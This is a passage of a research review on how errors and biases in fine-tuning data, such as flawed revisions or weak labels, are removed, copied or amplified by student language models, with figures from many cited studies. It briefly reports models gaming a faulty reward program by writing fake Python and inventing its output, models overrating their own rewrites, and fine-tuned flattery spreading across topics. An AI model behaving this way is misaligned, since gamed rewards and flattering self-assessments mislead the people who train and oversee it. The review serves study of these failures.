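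At a temperature of 0.001, which is nearly greedy, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above those of the players they had learned from. At temperature 1 they did not play better than those players, in line with Proposition 1. These results are more relevant to revisions than the proofs are, because most chess positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data, so the models had to combine what players did in similar positions.

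Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 per cent in games by the model capped at 1000. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. The researchers suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, favouring the most common move avoids many of those blunders.

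The model capped at 1500 did not play above the level of its data, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in the moves. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves varied most in the 1000 set, less in the 1300 set and least in the 1500 set. Stronger players may share more of their remaining mistakes, which a vote cannot remove. But they may also agree more often because they find the good move, so lower variety does not prove that they share mistakes. The other two models also levelled off near 1500, so the limit could instead be how much a model of this size can learn from written moves.

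In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the test with facts stated in sentences instead of chess. They invented a network of facts about fictional people, places and other things, so that GPT-2, their model, could not know any of them from pretraining. Each simulated expert knew 20 per cent of the facts and had a random wrong belief about each of the rest, such as the wrong country for a person. Together, the experts wrote 10 million paragraphs for fine-tuning.

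With 100 experts, the fine-tuned model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 per cent. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, while the other 80 were spread across different wrong answers.

This is strong evidence that a language model can learn right answers from fine-tuning data with scattered errors, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers drew each expert's errors independently, and many experts wrote about the same facts. Each expert also kept its own wrong beliefs, so with only one expert the model would have seen the same false statement every time. A single reviser with a fixed misconception is more like that one expert than the group of 100.

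### When noise still does damage

If voting worked perfectly, random errors would do no harm under greedy decoding as long as the right answer stayed the most common. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) casts doubt on this. The researchers fine-tuned three language models on 10,000 reviews, each with a positive or negative label, going through the data three times. In some runs they flipped 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the labels. In others they left the labels alone and added typing errors to the reviews. Accuracy on clean test reviews, under greedy decoding, was as follows:

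| Model | Clean data | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | 40% with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

Even with 40 per cent of the labels wrong, the right label outnumbered the wrong one by 60 to 40, so a student that fit the data perfectly and used greedy decoding should not have been harmed. One likely reason for the damage is that there were only two labels, so every error supported the same wrong answer. This gave the right answer a much smaller lead than the 40 to 6.7 in the ten-answer example. With limited data, a student may easily learn the wrong label for a particular kind of review.

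The flipped labels may not have been fully random either. A follow-up test with GPT-2 compared flipping the labels of random examples with flipping those of the examples that had the most influence on training. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, accuracy was 82.3 per cent when the examples were random and 75.5 per cent when they were influential, and the main results show the lower figure. Random flips still lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points, so the choice of examples explains only part of the loss.

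The results for Llama-2 were also unstable. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, accuracy was 95.7, 83.5 or 27.2 per cent depending on the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training data. A developer who did only one run could therefore conclude that the noise was harmless or that it was disastrous.

Even when there are many possible wrong answers, random errors can do serious harm on one task and little on another. For a question-answering task, the researchers replaced right answers with random answers to other questions. With 40 per cent replaced, Qwen2's score for overlap with the right answers fell from 68.0 to 49.7. In translation, where they substituted unrelated sentences, its score fell only from 44.8 to 42.7.

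Typing errors did little damage because they affected only the prompts. The answers were still correct, and the training loss was computed only on the answers. This suggests that a revision set can tolerate misspelt prompts, but it is little evidence about the effect of mistakes in the revisions themselves.

Mistakes inside a long answer also differ in how far they spread. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites Havrilla and Iyer, who found that language models tolerate many isolated slips in worked solutions, such as a single miscalculation, but are much more sensitive to logical errors that make all the later steps wrong. A revision with one wrong number can still teach the student many correct steps.

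The choice of loss also affects whether random errors cancel. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) reports that a small amount of label noise made fine-tuning with the usual loss collapse on a question-answering task, while a loss of −q, the negative of the probability given to the training answer, remained robust. The usual loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a few labels that the student considers very unlikely can have a large effect. The average of −q is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the most common answer. In effect, the vote happens during training instead of decoding, so the student would also learn a wrong answer that most of the revisions shared.

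Pretraining seems to tolerate far more noise, but for a different reason. Ru, Xie and colleagues (*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, 2025) trained models of GPT-2's size on web text mixed with sequences of random tokens. Loss on clean text rose by only 0.2 per cent when 5 per cent of the data was random, and by about 1 per cent when 20 per cent was random. With a simple classifier on top of each model, average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.2 per cent without noise and 71.3 per cent with 20 per cent noise.

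In this experiment, the nonsense was separate from the real text. A model could learn that random tokens follow other random tokens without changing what it predicted after a normal sentence. But a bad revision gives a wrong answer to a normal prompt, so it competes with the right answer. The small loss in pretraining is therefore not evidence that errors in revisions cancel.

### What "averages out" means

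When its training answers conflict, the student learns to give one of them rather than a blend, despite what the phrase "averages out" suggests. Trained on the earlier revisions that misdate a 1912 event to 1910 or 1914, it would learn to write one of those years, not 1912. Random errors can, however, split the probability among so many wrong answers that the right one is the most likely. Whether the student then gives the right answer depends on how it is sampled.

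Suppose the 2,000 bad rewrites in the developer's set of 10,000 contain unrelated mistakes. A student trained on the full set and sampled at a low temperature might avoid most of them on common kinds of prompt, but probably not on rare facts or on prompts it had memorised. If the developer then used the student as the next reviser and sampled it at temperature 1, as Bai and colleagues did with theirs, the mistakes that the low temperature had suppressed would enter the next training set.

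## What a model learns when errors follow a pattern

The third step of the claim is that a student learns errors that follow a pattern. The most direct test is to build training sets that have the same share of wrong answers and differ only in which answers are wrong or how they are wrong. If only the error rate mattered, every set would produce an equally good student.

The training loss gives a reason to expect otherwise. Suppose every prompt is a yes-or-no question and 20 per cent of the training answers are wrong. If the wrong answers fall on random prompts, a student minimises its loss on new prompts by giving the right answer a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is 0.50, as in the earlier example with 80 right words and 20 wrong ones, and greedy decoding always picks the right answer.

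Suppose the wrong answers are all on the longest fifth of the prompts. A student that can tell long prompts from short ones can predict every training answer, so its loss can fall to zero. It will then answer every long prompt wrongly at any temperature.

Both sets have the same error rate, but in the second the student lowers its loss by predicting the errors from the prompt.

### Same accuracy, different mistakes

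Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as part of the larger question of whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one's labels. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. The larger model usually did better than its supervisor, so it had not copied all the supervisor's mistakes.

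Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the same student model gets when it trains on correct labels. In one test, an older image classifier with 56.6 per cent accuracy labelled pictures for a stronger student. The student reached 64.2 per cent, and its ceiling was 74.9 per cent. It gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so the gap recovered was 0.42. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's errors did no harm.

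In an appendix, the researchers changed the errors themselves. They ran science questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its features, the numbers it computes internally for each question. Without changing the model, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that choose a label from a weighted sum of the features. A supervisor's probe could use only the first k features, while the student's probe could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the other features a weight of zero. The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

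The student trained on these labels was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. It also agreed with the supervisor on test questions much more often than the supervisor was right, a sign that it had copied the supervisor's errors. If a supervisor is right 80 per cent of the time, a perfect student agrees with it 80 per cent of the time. A student that agrees 90 per cent of the time must share at least half of the supervisor's mistakes.

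For comparison, Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until their accuracy matched the supervisors'. The student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves.

One condition combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. This is the closest of the three conditions to a real revision set, which probably contains both kinds of error.

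A linear probe can memorise far fewer individual labels than a fully fine-tuned model can, which may make random errors look more harmless than they are. But Burns and colleagues also compared error structures on several language datasets, using six sets of labels with the same accuracy. One set contained a weak model's real mistakes. For the others, they started from correct labels and flipped those of:

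- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which a strong model, trained on correct labels, was least confident
- the examples on which that strong model was most confident and right.

How much of the gap the student recovered varied widely across the six kinds of error. When trained on a weak model's mistakes, the student often improved at first and later began to copy them. It began copying much sooner when the errors fell on the longest prompts. With random flips, it often kept improving throughout. Stopping training early might therefore protect a student from subtle errors but not from simple ones, which it learns almost immediately.

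In the most extreme test, the researchers revealed the weak model's label by adding the line "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to each prompt, or the same line with "incorrect". The student could then match its training labels by repeating a word from the prompt. On average it recovered 0.002 ± 0.003 of the performance gap, compared with about 0.2 on the unmodified tasks. Adding a loss term that encourages confident predictions raised recovery to about 0.8 on the unmodified tasks, but to only 0.046 in this test, with large differences between tasks.

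Because the line was also in the test prompts, the result shows that the student followed a reliable cue in the prompt instead of using its knowledge of the subject, not that it had lost that knowledge. Some revision sets may contain similar cues. For example, if the revisions usually agree with the opinions users state, a stated opinion predicts the revision.

### Models that learn addition from their own answers

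*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) studies a model trained on its own answers, which is closer to training a model on its own revisions than those experiments, in which one model taught another. The researchers first trained a small transformer on two million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first so that the model could carry as it went. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, and the researchers trained it on those answers together with the earlier data. The model learned to add numbers of more than 100 digits almost perfectly, without anyone checking its answers.

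On some tasks this process broke down because wrong answers accumulated. To find out how much error the model could take, Lee and colleagues first examined its natural mistakes. It tended to leave out digits near the end of an answer or to write a digit that was off by one. They then put four kinds of artificial error into the training answers after round 5 or round 20 and let the process run for five more rounds:

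| Kind of error | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Uniform | A random number of the same length replaces the whole answer |
| Perturb | Random changes of one, up or down, in the last three digits |
| Drop-digits | One, two or three of the last three digits are missing |
| Drop-perturb | Changes of one, followed by missing digits |

Enough errors made the model fail on longer problems. Missing digits and off-by-one changes did more harm than uniform noise, even though a random number is much further from the right answer than a number with one digit slightly wrong.

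A likely explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that random answers are easy to tell apart from correct ones. If half of the training answers are random, an answer that starts with the right digit has a 91 per cent chance of being entirely correct, and one that starts with two right digits has a 99 per cent chance. The random answers therefore have almost no influence on what the student learns to write after a correct beginning. An answer with mistakes only at the end begins like a correct one, so its wrong digits take probability directly from the right ones. That probability is also split among fewer wrong digits. If half of the answers have a digit that is one too high or one too low, the right digit keeps 50 per cent and its two neighbours get 25 per cent each.

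Bad revisions are usually more like systematic errors than random ones. A rewrite that is sensible except for one altered date or one extra caveat gives the student model no early sign that something is wrong.

Lee and colleagues also took a model that had trained itself on problems of up to 18 digits and added 19-digit problems to its training data, replacing a chosen share of the new answers with random numbers. The model still performed well on 19- and 20-digit problems when 80 per cent of the 19-digit answers were random. The shorter problems kept their original answers, so random answers made up a smaller share of the whole training mix, about 40 per cent if the researchers followed their usual recipe of drawing half the examples from the newest set.

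The researchers then compared these models with others trained on self-generated answers of similar accuracy. With the same amount of data and training, the self-generated answers produced worse models. This comparison is probably the most relevant to revisions, because the errors were the model's own rather than designed by the researchers.

The researchers also varied the amount of data. They took ten models that had learned to add numbers of up to 10 digits and had each one answer between 10,000 and 1,000,000 problems with 11 digits. Each model then trained on its own answers. The researchers repeated smaller sets more often, so the total number of 11-digit examples seen in training stayed the same. Unexpectedly, larger sets led to worse results on both 11- and 12-digit problems for models that had been less than 98 per cent accurate. The more accurate models showed no clear trend.

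With random errors, more data usually helps, as it did for Rolnick and colleagues' digit classifiers. Lee and colleagues suggest that a greater variety of wrong examples biases the model more. A model trained on a small set repeated many times may memorise the individual mistakes, while one trained on a large set of different mistakes may learn the pattern behind them. A developer who tries to fix a flawed revision set by generating ten times as many revisions with the same pipeline could therefore make the student model worse.

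A predictable error can also be easier to remove. In ordinary addition, with the leading digit first, training on unfiltered answers failed after a few rounds. Wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers discarded any answer noticeably shorter than the longest in the batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98 per cent on problems of up to 70 digits. The researchers did not need the correct answers to apply the filter, but they had to know what kind of mistake to look for.

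### Why a student corrects some mistakes

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains when a student model will correct its teacher. Suppose a teacher mislabels one film review but correctly labels most of its paraphrases. If the student tends to give similar reviews the same label, copying the mistake would lead it to mislabel the paraphrases too, which would raise its training loss. Its loss is lower if it labels the review correctly. But if the teacher also mislabels the paraphrases, the student can copy all of the mistakes without raising its loss.

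Their theorem puts a limit on the student's error. Let α be the share of the teacher's labels that are wrong, and D the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher. The student's error can't exceed D + α, because it can be wrong only where the teacher is wrong or where the two disagree. The theorem improves on this when wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and under some further conditions, the limit is

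D + α(1 − 3c/2)

c measures how well the wrongly labelled examples connect to the correctly labelled ones. If a student gets a large group of the correctly labelled examples right, the share of wrongly labelled examples that neighbour this group is at least c times the group's own share. When c is above 2/3, the second term is negative, and the student can be more accurate than its teacher even if it disagrees with the teacher fairly often.

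Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a very crude teacher. It called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. The results, with the student's error taken from the worst of five runs, were:

| True class | Teacher's error | Connection (c) | Limit from the theorem | Student's error |
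|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The limits come from a tighter version of the formula. The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theorem predicted which class would improve, although the researchers had to estimate c using paraphrases from other models.

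The outcome depends on both the student and the teacher. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that represented each review only as word counts could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then reproduce all the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact version of this for linear students. It splits a teacher's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. In the simplest case, the student's average squared error is A + B, where A is the error it would have even with correct labels and B is the size of the part it can represent. The rest of the teacher's error does not add to the student's. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations that differ only in which part of that error the student can represent. The student's error is 3 when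 it can represent the smaller part and 6 when it can represent the larger part.

This formula doesn't carry over exactly to language models, because fine-tuning them is not linear. But it shows why the error rate alone cannot determine how much harm a set of labels will do, even in a case simple enough to solve completely.

### Experiments with written text

Krestnikov also trained models on written mathematical problems whose wrong solutions all followed one false rule. Half of the training solutions were wrong, as in the earlier experiment with random errors. The largest models assigned 49 per cent of the probability to the correct solution, about what exact copying of the training data would produce, compared with 59 per cent after training with random errors. With greedy decoding, models of this size solved 36 per cent of test problems after training with the false rule and 53 per cent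 after training with random errors.

A follow-up with larger models, of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, varied how predictable the errors were. For each problem the program could produce about 17 different wrong solutions, and Krestnikov changed how it chose among them. The table gives the correct solution's share of the probability, compared with all the wrong solutions that the program could have produced:

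| How the program chose the wrong solution | Share for the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54–57% |
| By a fixed formula too complicated for the models to learn | 53–56% |
| By one digit of the problem | 43–45% |

The complicated formula always produced the same mistake on the same problem, yet its errors affected the models much as random errors would. This fits the earlier point that whether an error is systematic or random can depend on the observer.

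The figure for the simplest formula is harder to interpret. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular wrong one in the training data, by 65 to 35 per cent at one model size. Krestnikov could not tell whether the low share meant that the models had moved towards the false system or become less sure of the arithmetic. One false rule was an exception to the main pattern. It changed only the first multiplication, left the other steps correct, and lost some probability to the correct solution.

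Krestnikov ran a similar test on Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text showed no preference for the true version. In the mathematical experiments, models preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent did. All these models were trained from scratch, however, whereas a student model pretrained on text about France already has some knowledge that could counteract the error.

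*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on data with wrong labels. BERT tolerated artificial label noise, but its performance fell substantially with realistic noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depended on the text.

The same contrast is stronger in reinforcement learning. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on arithmetic, using a program that rewarded correct answers. When the program made a moderate number of random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but reached about the same level. When it rewarded any answer containing the word "Certainly", they stopped improving too early. When the rewarded word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models learned to write something like Python code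 and invent its output.

Some systematic errors were harmless. When the program wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and then improved normally. Egashira and colleagues also found that the initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Training could collapse even if the program accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the models then learned to produce more of the wrong answers it accepted.

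A student that trains on a fixed set of revisions can't increase the number of errors in that set, so these results overstate the danger for a single round of supervised fine-tuning. They are more relevant to a pipeline in which a judge selects revisions and the student then produces the next batch. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward programs, concludes that the harm depends less on how often errors occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. It adds that random errors can also lower the final result when the training budget is limited.

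In one study, though, random errors seem to have done more harm than patterned ones. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, trained a model to read medical scans, using labels that a language model had extracted from radiologists' reports. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a scan with a given finding above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. AUC was 0.856 with the original labels. Treating every "uncertain" label as negative lowered it to 0.828, treating every one as positive lowered it to 0.785, and assigning them at random lowered it to 0.770. Flipping 40 per cent of labels at random reduced it to 0.529.

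These conditions did not contain equal numbers of errors, since many of the uncertain cases may really have been negative. AUC also measures only the order in which a model ranks scans, so it can miss a general bias towards "positive". When the researchers flipped every label in the same experiment, making the errors perfectly consistent, the AUC fell to 0.135. The model had clearly learned the pattern, because it could tell the scans apart quite well but with the answers reversed.

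### From labels to revisions

The experiments agree that, at the same error rate, a student model is more likely to copy errors it can predict than errors it can't. But most of the experiments used tasks with short answers that are either right or wrong, and free-text revisions differ from these in several ways.

A bad revision is rarely wrong throughout, and isolated mistakes in a worked solution do less harm than mistakes that carry into later steps. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024), models tolerated isolated mistakes even without clean training examples, but high levels of mistakes that carried into later steps destroyed their performance. Those mistakes also produce more wrong steps in total, so the two kinds were not compared at equal error rates.

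A model may learn common faults in revisions more easily than those in the experiments. For example, a stock warning on medical questions uses nearly the same words every time and appears with a topic that any language model can recognise. In this respect it is more like the errors on the longest prompts than like a weak model's mistakes on difficult questions.

Burns and colleagues mostly used students much stronger than their supervisors, and the strongest students copied the fewest mistakes. In a revision pipeline, by contrast, the student is often the reviser or an earlier copy of it. Such a student shares most of the reviser's internal features, so it can probably represent whatever pattern the reviser's errors follow, as the student could in the first linear-probe condition.

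However, the student isn't given everything the reviser had. In Constitutional AI, the training data left out the critique and the randomly chosen principle behind it. A student given only the question about stealing from a grocery store can't predict when a critique will mention young children and lead the reviser to drop the statement that theft is illegal. If such a critique came up in one revision in sixteen, the student would omit the statement about one time in sixteen when sampled at temperature 1, and greedy decoding would usually include it. If most of the principles led the reviser to omit the statement, the student could predict the omission from the question alone.

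## When a learned bias becomes stronger than in the data

A student amplifies a bias if its answers show the bias more often or more strongly than its training revisions did. If the frequency and strength are the same, it has copied the bias. For example, if 60 per cent of the revisions hedge, a student that hedges in 80 per cent of its answers has amplified the bias, as has one that adds three caveats where the revisions added one.

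*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the difference with photographs of health workers. Two thirds of the labels are "nurse" and one third are "doctor", but nothing in the pictures shows which label is right. With the same learned probabilities, a model that samples its labels keeps the share of nurses at two thirds, while one that always picks the likelier label labels everyone a nurse.

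### Decoding

A low temperature amplifies a common bias in the same way that it removes scattered errors. It raises the odds of a hedge to the power 1/T. If 60 per cent of revisions hedge, the odds are 1.5 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares them to 2.25 to 1, which is 69 per cent. For a student that fits its revisions perfectly and makes a single choice between hedging and not hedging, the rates are:

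| Revisions that hedge | Temperature 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 84% | 100% |

Greedy decoding therefore removes a bias that appears in fewer than half of the revisions and completes one that appears in more than half.

One-word answers come closest to this simple case. *B-score* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o picked a digit at temperature 0, it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1.5 it still picked 7 about 40 per cent of the time, so raising the temperature weakened the bias but didn't remove it.

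Longer answers follow the table only roughly, because hedging in a long answer involves many word choices. The wording can even reverse the result. Suppose 60 per cent of revisions hedge, split equally among three openings, while the other 40 per cent all open with the same word. A temperature of 0.5 then lowers the hedging rate from 60 to 43 per cent, and greedy decoding never hedges. If instead 30 per cent hedge, all beginning with "It depends", and the rest are split equally among seven other openings, a temperature of 0.5 raises the rate from 30 to 56 per cent, and greedy decoding always hedges. Stock phrases are therefore more likely to become more frequent than hedges with varied wording.

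Hedges can also appear at several points in an answer. If an answer has five such points, each with an independent one-in-six chance of a hedge, about 60 per cent of answers contain at least one. At a temperature of 0.5, only 18 per cent do. Under greedy decoding none do, because omitting the hedge is more likely at every point.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains why temperature sampling generally differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Temperature sampling rescales the probabilities separately at each token, by a factor that depends on the text so far. The two methods match only if the product of these factors is the same for every possible text, which is rarely true.

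A bias can become much stronger on individual prompts while the overall share barely changes. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B wrote short stories about people in 60 occupations. Greedy decoding raised the overall share of female protagonists only from 78.6 to 81.7 per cent. But greedy decoding produces the same story every time it is given the same prompt, so the share for each prompt must be either 0 or 100 per cent. Increases on some prompts nearly cancelled decreases on others.

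### Repeated passes

A bias can also build up before training starts. Suppose a reviser makes four passes, has a 0.2 chance of adding a hedge in each, and never removes one. Then 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, of the final revisions contain a hedge. A student that hedges in 59 per cent of its answers has only matched the rate in its data, even though a single pass adds a hedge to 20 per cent of answers.

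Which passes the student is trained on also matters. Bai and colleagues used revisions from all four. In this example, the hedging rates after each pass would be 20, 36, 49 and 59 per cent, an average of 41 per cent. If hedging were a single yes-or-no choice, a student using greedy decoding would always hedge if trained only on the final pass, but never if trained on all four.

The calculation assumes that the passes are independent and that no pass removes a hedge. If each pass also had a 0.6 chance of removing an existing hedge, the rate would level off at 25 per cent. If the reviser hedged on the same fifth of the prompts every time, the rate would stay at 20 per cent, but those answers could end up with four caveats each, so the bias would become stronger but not more frequent.

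The next round can raise the rate again even if every student copies its data perfectly. If a student that hedges in 59 per cent of its first answers becomes the next reviser, and each of its four passes again has a 0.2 chance of adding a hedge, 83 per cent of the new final revisions will contain one. Many rounds of self-training can also reduce the quality and variety of a model's answers.

Taori and Hashimoto calculated a limit on this kind of growth. In their setting, each round adds m new examples from people and k from the latest model to a growing dataset. Suppose that training never moves a model's bias more than δ away from the bias of its data, and that this gap does not widen as the dataset grows. The total change then never exceeds

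δ(m + k)/m

If models write 80 per cent of the new examples, the limit is 5δ. If they write all of them, m is zero and the formula gives no limit.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the effect of decoding by repeatedly fine-tuning GPT-2 to complete sentences from the web. The model wrote 80 per cent of the new examples. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the average number per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds. With sampling that excluded only the least likely tokens, it rose from 0.4 to 0.6. The increase under beam search exceeded the limit they had calculated. They attribute this to the fact that beam search doesn't guarantee that a model's output will match its data.

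### Selection by the model's own judgment

Some pipelines have a model score several revisions and keep the best one. If 30 per cent of revisions are hedged and the model always scores hedged revisions higher, picking the best of four raises the hedged share to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. A model fine-tuned on these revisions can then hedge nearly every time under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

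In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how models judge their own rewrites. They defined self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its own output and the output's true score. In one test, models translated sentences from Yoruba into English, criticised their translations and rewrote them up to ten times. The program kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Scores ranged from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation.

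A human rater checked 50 examples from the start and end of the process for each of three models. The models' average overestimates were:

| Model | First translation | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |

The rater found no measurable improvement in quality, so the gap widened because the models' scores for their own work rose. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as one about four rats that had developed diabetes. Two rewrites changed "added" to "clarified" and then to "elaborated" but did not correct the description of the animals. GPT-4's score for its translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

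Xu and colleagues had models score several of their own translations and choose the one they scored highest. On average, LLaMA2-7B overestimated the quality of its translations by 8.75 points when it wrote only one, and by 20.9 points when it chose from 32.

Part of such an increase would occur even if the model's scoring errors were random, because selecting the translation with the highest score can turn random errors into a systematic overestimate. If 32 translations are equally good and their scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the model will overrate the selected translation by about two standard deviations of the error on average.

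These results are about bias in a model's assessment of its own text, not bias in the text itself. Xu and colleagues did not train a student on the selected translations, so they did not measure amplification through fine-tuning. Feedback from a separate program with access to a correct translation reduced the overestimates and led to real improvements. Self-bias levelled off after the fifth pass in the largest LLaMA2 model but kept growing in the smaller versions.

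Later work has weakened the idea that models generally favour their own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier studies of self-preference, though not Xu and colleagues' experiment. It took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a competing one and replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge voted for both poor answers equally often, its mistakes came from poor judgment rather than self-preference. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant in this comparison. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33.5 per cent of the vote, but gave other models' wrong answers a larger share. But Gemma 2 9B still clearly favoured its own weaker answers on open-ended requests.

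Models also seem willing to accept corrections when the fault is easy to check. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered models fixes, such as adding a required word, that a program had verified. Models rejected 15.3 per cent of fixes to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4 per cent of the same fixes. With only 85 drafts, the difference could easily be due to chance. The study used mid-tier models and simple instructions, so it does not rule out self-preference about style, such as how much to hedge.

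A judge that favors hedges in anyone's writing would select just as many of them as a judge that favors them because the text is its own, so the distinction matters little for amplification.

### Spread to other prompts

A student can also carry a habit over to prompts where the revisions never showed it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* by fine-tuning five models on answers about one topic and testing them on others. Some training sets contained excessively flattering answers to legal or medical questions, and others contained unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports.

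Flattery appeared on untrained topics, such as finance and sport, at about the same rate as on the trained one, but unsafe advice spread less. The researchers converted each rate to a position on the normal curve (the probit transform), and on this scale the rates on trained and untrained topics lay close to a straight line. For flattery, this line was close to equality. When models learned unsafe advice about extreme sports and then answered medical questions, the slope was 0.39 to 0.66 for four models and 0.16 for the fifth.

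Common ways of restraining fine-tuning, such as penalising large parameters, reduced the spread of a habit to other topics mostly by making the model learn less of it on the trained topic. Training only three of the network's later layers reduced the spread for a given amount of learning on the trained topic when the habit was unsafe advice, but not when it was flattery. Hedging might spread as easily as flattery, since it also suits almost any topic, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not test it.

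Opinions can spread in the same way. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, all in dry academic prose. A judge model rated the fine-tuned models' answers on a political scale from 0 to 1. On topics outside economics, such as criminal justice, the right-leaning set moved answers 0.19 to the right on average, and the left-leaning set moved them 0.17 to the left. The shifts were smaller in Gemma-3 12B, at 0.04 and 0.09 respectively.

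Graham and colleagues use "amplification" to mean that fine-tuning shifts a model more than putting five of the training examples in the prompt does. This comparison does not show that the bias became stronger than in the training data. Their more extreme examples come closer. In one, they trained a model on 100 answers about music that favoured country songs and had no political content. On 85 questions designed to draw out hard-right views, its average extremity score was 0.65, compared with 0.09 for the original model.

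The fine-tuning data in these experiments covered only one topic, but a revision set usually covers many. If the cooking answers in a revision set contain no hedges, they give the student evidence against hedging about cooking, which can limit how far hedging spreads from other topics. Graham and colleagues tested a weaker form of this protection by mixing their economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The left-trained model kept about half of its shift and still leaned left on all ten topics tested, while the right-trained model kept a significant shift on only two.

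Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, likewise found that training a model on one political topic changed its stance on others. Suppressing a small share of the model's neurons during training reduced this spread by 20 per cent on average.

Some changes have no obvious connection to the training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that training a model to support certain sports teams changed its political answers in directions that had no clear explanation. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's probability of naming a given animal moved up or down even when the training data favoured no animal. The probability fluctuated most for animals the model already favoured. A rise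 in hedging after training is therefore weak evidence of spread unless hedging rises less in a comparison model trained on similar data without the hedges.

### The case for plain copying

All of these routes can strengthen a bias even if supervised fine-tuning itself does not strengthen it on the prompts it covers. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the shares in the revisions, so a well-fitted student sampled at temperature 1 reproduces the rate of every feature, including those that depend on many word choices. The complications of low-temperature decoding do not arise at this temperature.

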